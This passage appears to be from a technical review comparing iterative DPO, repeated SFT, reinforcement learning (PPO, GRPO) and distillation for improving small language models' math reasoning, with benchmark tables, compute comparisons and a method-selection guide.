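Tu and colleagues conclude that DPO-VP performs at the level of reinforcement learning. The five-test averages support this, but they depend heavily on AMC23, where DPO-VP solved 27 of 40 problems, PURE-VR solved 24 and SimpleRL-Zoo solved 23. On the three larger tests, DPO-VP is about four points behind PURE-VR and SimpleRL-Zoo, and level with the other two models.

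DPO-VP's gains held up better outside the training domain. It averaged 51.4% on the five less similar tests, compared with 47.9% for PURE-VR and 52.0% for SimpleRL-Zoo.

A second set of runs comes from Online-DPO-R1, a project by the open-source group RLHFlow. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) paired the highest-reward answer with the lowest-reward one for DPO, and for RAFT they used the same loop without the wrong answers. The project also released a PPO model.

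| Training | Five tests | Three larger tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2 | 27.2 |
| RAFT | 44.4 | 48.9 |
| Iterative DPO | 47.0 | 48.5 |
| PPO | 51.8 | 51.1 |
| SFT only | 44.4 | 46.4 |
| SFT, then iterative DPO | 51.8 | 55.4 |

DPO's lead over RAFT comes from solving three more problems on AMC23 and two more on AIME24. On the larger tests, learning from wrong answers made no visible difference. PPO beat DPO by both measures, but running SFT before DPO helped more than switching to PPO, at least on the larger tests.

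Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, made the most careful comparison. They tuned each method separately, averaged 16 answers per problem, and left out AIME24 because its results were too noisy. On the same three larger tests, iterative DPO scored 48.8%, RAFT 52.3%, PPO 52.5% and GRPO 56.3%.

Almost two thirds of the gap between DPO and GRPO came from Minerva-Math, where DPO scored 31.2% and GRPO 45.5%. The DPO run used Online-DPO-R1's code, while the reinforcement learning runs used another framework, so the runs may differ in more than the loss function. Still, iterative DPO without prior SFT scored about 49% on these tests in all three sources, and the best reinforcement learning run in each scored between 51% and 56%.

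### What DPO saves

Tu and colleagues trained DPO-VP in about a day on four A800s, which are similar to A100s. PURE-VR took a day on eight A100s, and SimpleRL-Zero took a day and a half on 32 of the faster H100s.

The DPO-VP paper gives the run time on a single A800 as two days in one place and about three in another. Three days fits its other figures better. On four GPUs, each of the six rounds took 2 to 2.5 hours of sampling and an hour of training, for a total of 72 to 84 GPU-hours, or 3 to 3.5 days on one GPU. PURE-VR used 192 GPU-hours, so DPO-VP took a little less than half the GPU time.

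The lower hardware requirement may matter more than the total compute. The whole DPO-VP procedure fits on one 80 GB GPU. Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 H200s for training and at least 8 more to generate answers. DPO's training step also takes less memory than GRPO's because it uses only two answers per problem rather than the whole group of answers.

### Is DPO better than repeated SFT?

Results on Qwen2.5-Math-7B give little reason to prefer DPO to repeated SFT. In Xiong, Yao and colleagues' comparison, RAFT, a form of repeated SFT, beat DPO by 3.5 points. A version of RAFT with PPO-style clipping reached 56.1%, almost the same as GRPO. RAFT sampled answers to 1,024 problems at a time, so it refreshed its training data often, which may explain part of its lead over DPO.

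One study suggests that a wrong final answer may be too coarse a signal to learn from, since it doesn't show which steps were wrong. The study also found that GRPO's main advantage over a simpler reinforcement learning method came from ignoring problems for which the model produced no right answers. Iterative DPO gets this benefit automatically, because those problems yield no preference pairs.

*GroupDPO* (2026) gives a different result. It starts with models that had already been through SFT, and compares DPO on the best and worst samples with further SFT on accepted samples. The DPO runs included an NLL term. At the end of training, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 scored 84.0% on MATH-500 with DPO and 75.4% with SFT. On AIME24, the scores were 30.8% and 15.8%. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 did not benefit from DPO on MATH-500, scoring 37.6% with DPO and 38.4% with SFT.

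This fits Wu and colleagues' rule that DPO needs a model that already succeeds on about half its tries. But by that rule Qwen2.5-Math-7B should also have been a good candidate, so the rule cannot explain everything. Repeated SFT on the same samples is worth running as a comparison, and it takes little extra work because the sampling and marking are already done.

### Does reinforcement learning win in longer runs?

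The usual argument against iterative DPO is that it explores less. Within a round, the model trains on answers from an earlier version of itself and generates no new ones until the next round. Tu and colleagues concede that DPO lacks exploration and the potential to keep improving over long training. Their model's performance had nearly levelled off after three rounds, although raising the sampling temperature then brought further gains.

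Xiong, Yao and colleagues found that RAFT, a form of repeated SFT, improved faster than GRPO for the first 100 to 200 iterations. RAFT's entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens, then fell quickly, and GRPO overtook it. The same may happen with DPO, but that test didn't include DPO. Lanchantin and colleagues saw entropy fall sharply under both GRPO and regularly refreshed DPO, so reinforcement learning doesn't avoid the problem either.

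The evidence against whole-answer DPO is stronger for long answers. *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* compared DPO and GRPO using the same amount of training data. GRPO's average score across four tests of mathematics, science and logic was higher by 6.4 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B, 6.5 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 8.4 on Llama-3.1-8B. Step-DPO closed nearly all of this gap, so the likely cause is poor credit assignment rather than DPO itself.

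None of this directly shows that GRPO overtakes iterative DPO in long runs. A direct test would train both from the same model, with equal compute, well past the point where DPO levels off.

One result on a very small model seems to favour DPO. Rao and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B and averaged its scores on five mathematics tests. GRPO peaked at 34.8%, while DPO peaked at 36.3% without a long chain of thought and 40.6% with one. However, GRPO had one iteration on 7,500 MATH problems, while DPO drew on 40,000 problems of mixed difficulty. There is also no score for the untrained model in either answer mode. Rao and colleagues warn against reading the results as a win over well-tuned reinforcement learning.

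### Distillation

Distillation can teach a small model reasoning that it would rarely produce on its own. DeepSeek trained small Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples from its much larger R1 model. *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* compares these models with versions trained first on about a tenth as much SFT data from R1, then with DPO or GRPO.

| Model and test | SFT, then DPO | SFT, then GRPO | Full distillation |
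|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH-500 | 76.5 | 82.1 | 83.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, AIME24 | 12.0 | 25.2 | 28.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, BoardGameQA | 51.8 | 56.0 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 87.4 | 89.7 | 92.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME24 | 36.0 | 46.5 | 55.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, BoardGameQA | 54.5 | 57.5 | 42.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 74.1 | 86.5 | 89.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME24 | 32.4 | 42.0 | 50.4 |
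| Llama-3.1-8B, BoardGameQA | 56.0 | 64.5 | 46.0 |

Full distillation scored highest in every mathematics comparison. The other two methods did better on logic, probably because their training data were closer to that test. Llama-3.1-8B learned a great deal from a teacher's answers, even though Tu and colleagues' single round of DPO on self-generated answers barely improved the same base model, leaving it at about 20% on MATH-500.

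Fine-tuning on a small set of excellent data can make a small model worse at math. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-4-Mini, Microsoft's 3.8-billion-parameter model, on two well-known datasets, each with about 1,000 examples or fewer. The model's MATH-500 score fell from 71.8% to 57.8% with one dataset and to 47.0% with the other. They argue that small models need to see many reasoning examples before a short, carefully chosen set can help.

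### What recent small reasoning models use

Many open small reasoning models combine these methods, starting with distillation. Bespoke-Stratos-7B (2025) and OpenThinker-7B (2025) follow DeepSeek's approach of SFT on a larger model's solutions. DeepScaleR (2025) applies reinforcement learning to a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model.

Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning uses all three kinds of training. Xu and colleagues first trained Phi-4-Mini on a large set of correct solutions, then on a smaller set of harder problems. They then ran one pass of DPO, followed by reinforcement learning in which the final answer was checked. The table gives the score after each stage. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions.

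| Stage | AIME24 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-Mini | 10.0 | 71.8 | 36.9 |
| Large-scale distillation | 30.0 | 82.9 | 42.6 |
| Distillation on selected problems | 43.3 | 89.3 | 48.3 |
| DPO | 50.0 | 93.6 | 49.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 57.5 | 94.6 | 52.0 |

Distillation produced most of the gain. DPO added 4.3 points on MATH-500 (about 21 problems) and 6.7 points on AIME24 (two problems). Reinforcement learning added less than DPO on MATH-500 but more on the science questions.

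The DPO stage doesn't count as self-improvement, because Phi-4-Mini did not generate the pairs. DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, generated about eight solutions for each problem without any, and public datasets supplied more reasoning examples. Distillation used the correct solutions, and DPO used the incorrect ones, which would otherwise have been discarded, as the rejected responses. *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) reports that an earlier version of the model also used about 300,000 pairs from larger models.

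After DPO, the model's pass@k on AIME24 was well above that of the original Phi-4-Mini. Reinforcement learning then raised it by about 7 points on average. The published curve doesn't show the model just before DPO, so we can't tell how much of the earlier gain came from DPO and how much from distillation, which Xu and colleagues credit with extending what the model could solve. The gain from reinforcement learning conflicts with Yue and colleagues' finding that a model without this training catches up with the trained one when both get many tries. AIME24 has only 30 problems, too few to resolve the disagreement.

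Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning is good evidence for using DPO between distillation and reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show whether the small model could have generated the pairs itself or whether more rounds of DPO would have helped.

### Which method to choose

If a suitable teacher model is available, distillation is usually the best starting point. Otherwise, the choice depends mainly on how often the small model already solves the training problems and how much hardware is available. The table assumes that a script can check the final answers, except where noted. The cut-off of one half comes from Wu and colleagues' rule, and the rest of the table is judgement based on the comparisons above.

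| Starting ability | Answers or solutions available | Hardware | Suggested method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Many solutions from a strong teacher | One or more GPUs | Distillation, then DPO or GRPO if the model still makes many mistakes |
| Solves less than half its tries | Some worked solutions | One or more GPUs | SFT on those solutions, then measure again |
| Solves less than half its tries | Final answers only | One or more GPUs | Repeated SFT on right answers, starting with easier problems |
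| Solves at least half its tries | Final answers only | One to four GPUs | Iterative DPO with short rounds, and repeated SFT on the same samples for comparison |
| Solves at least half its tries | Final answers only | Eight or more GPUs | GRPO, especially if accuracy matters more than cost |
| Solves at least half its tries | A few hundred known answers for checking | One to four GPUs | One or two rounds of DPO on majority votes |
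| Solves at least half its tries, with very long solutions | Final answers only | Enough to complete solutions many times from each step | Step-level DPO or GRPO |
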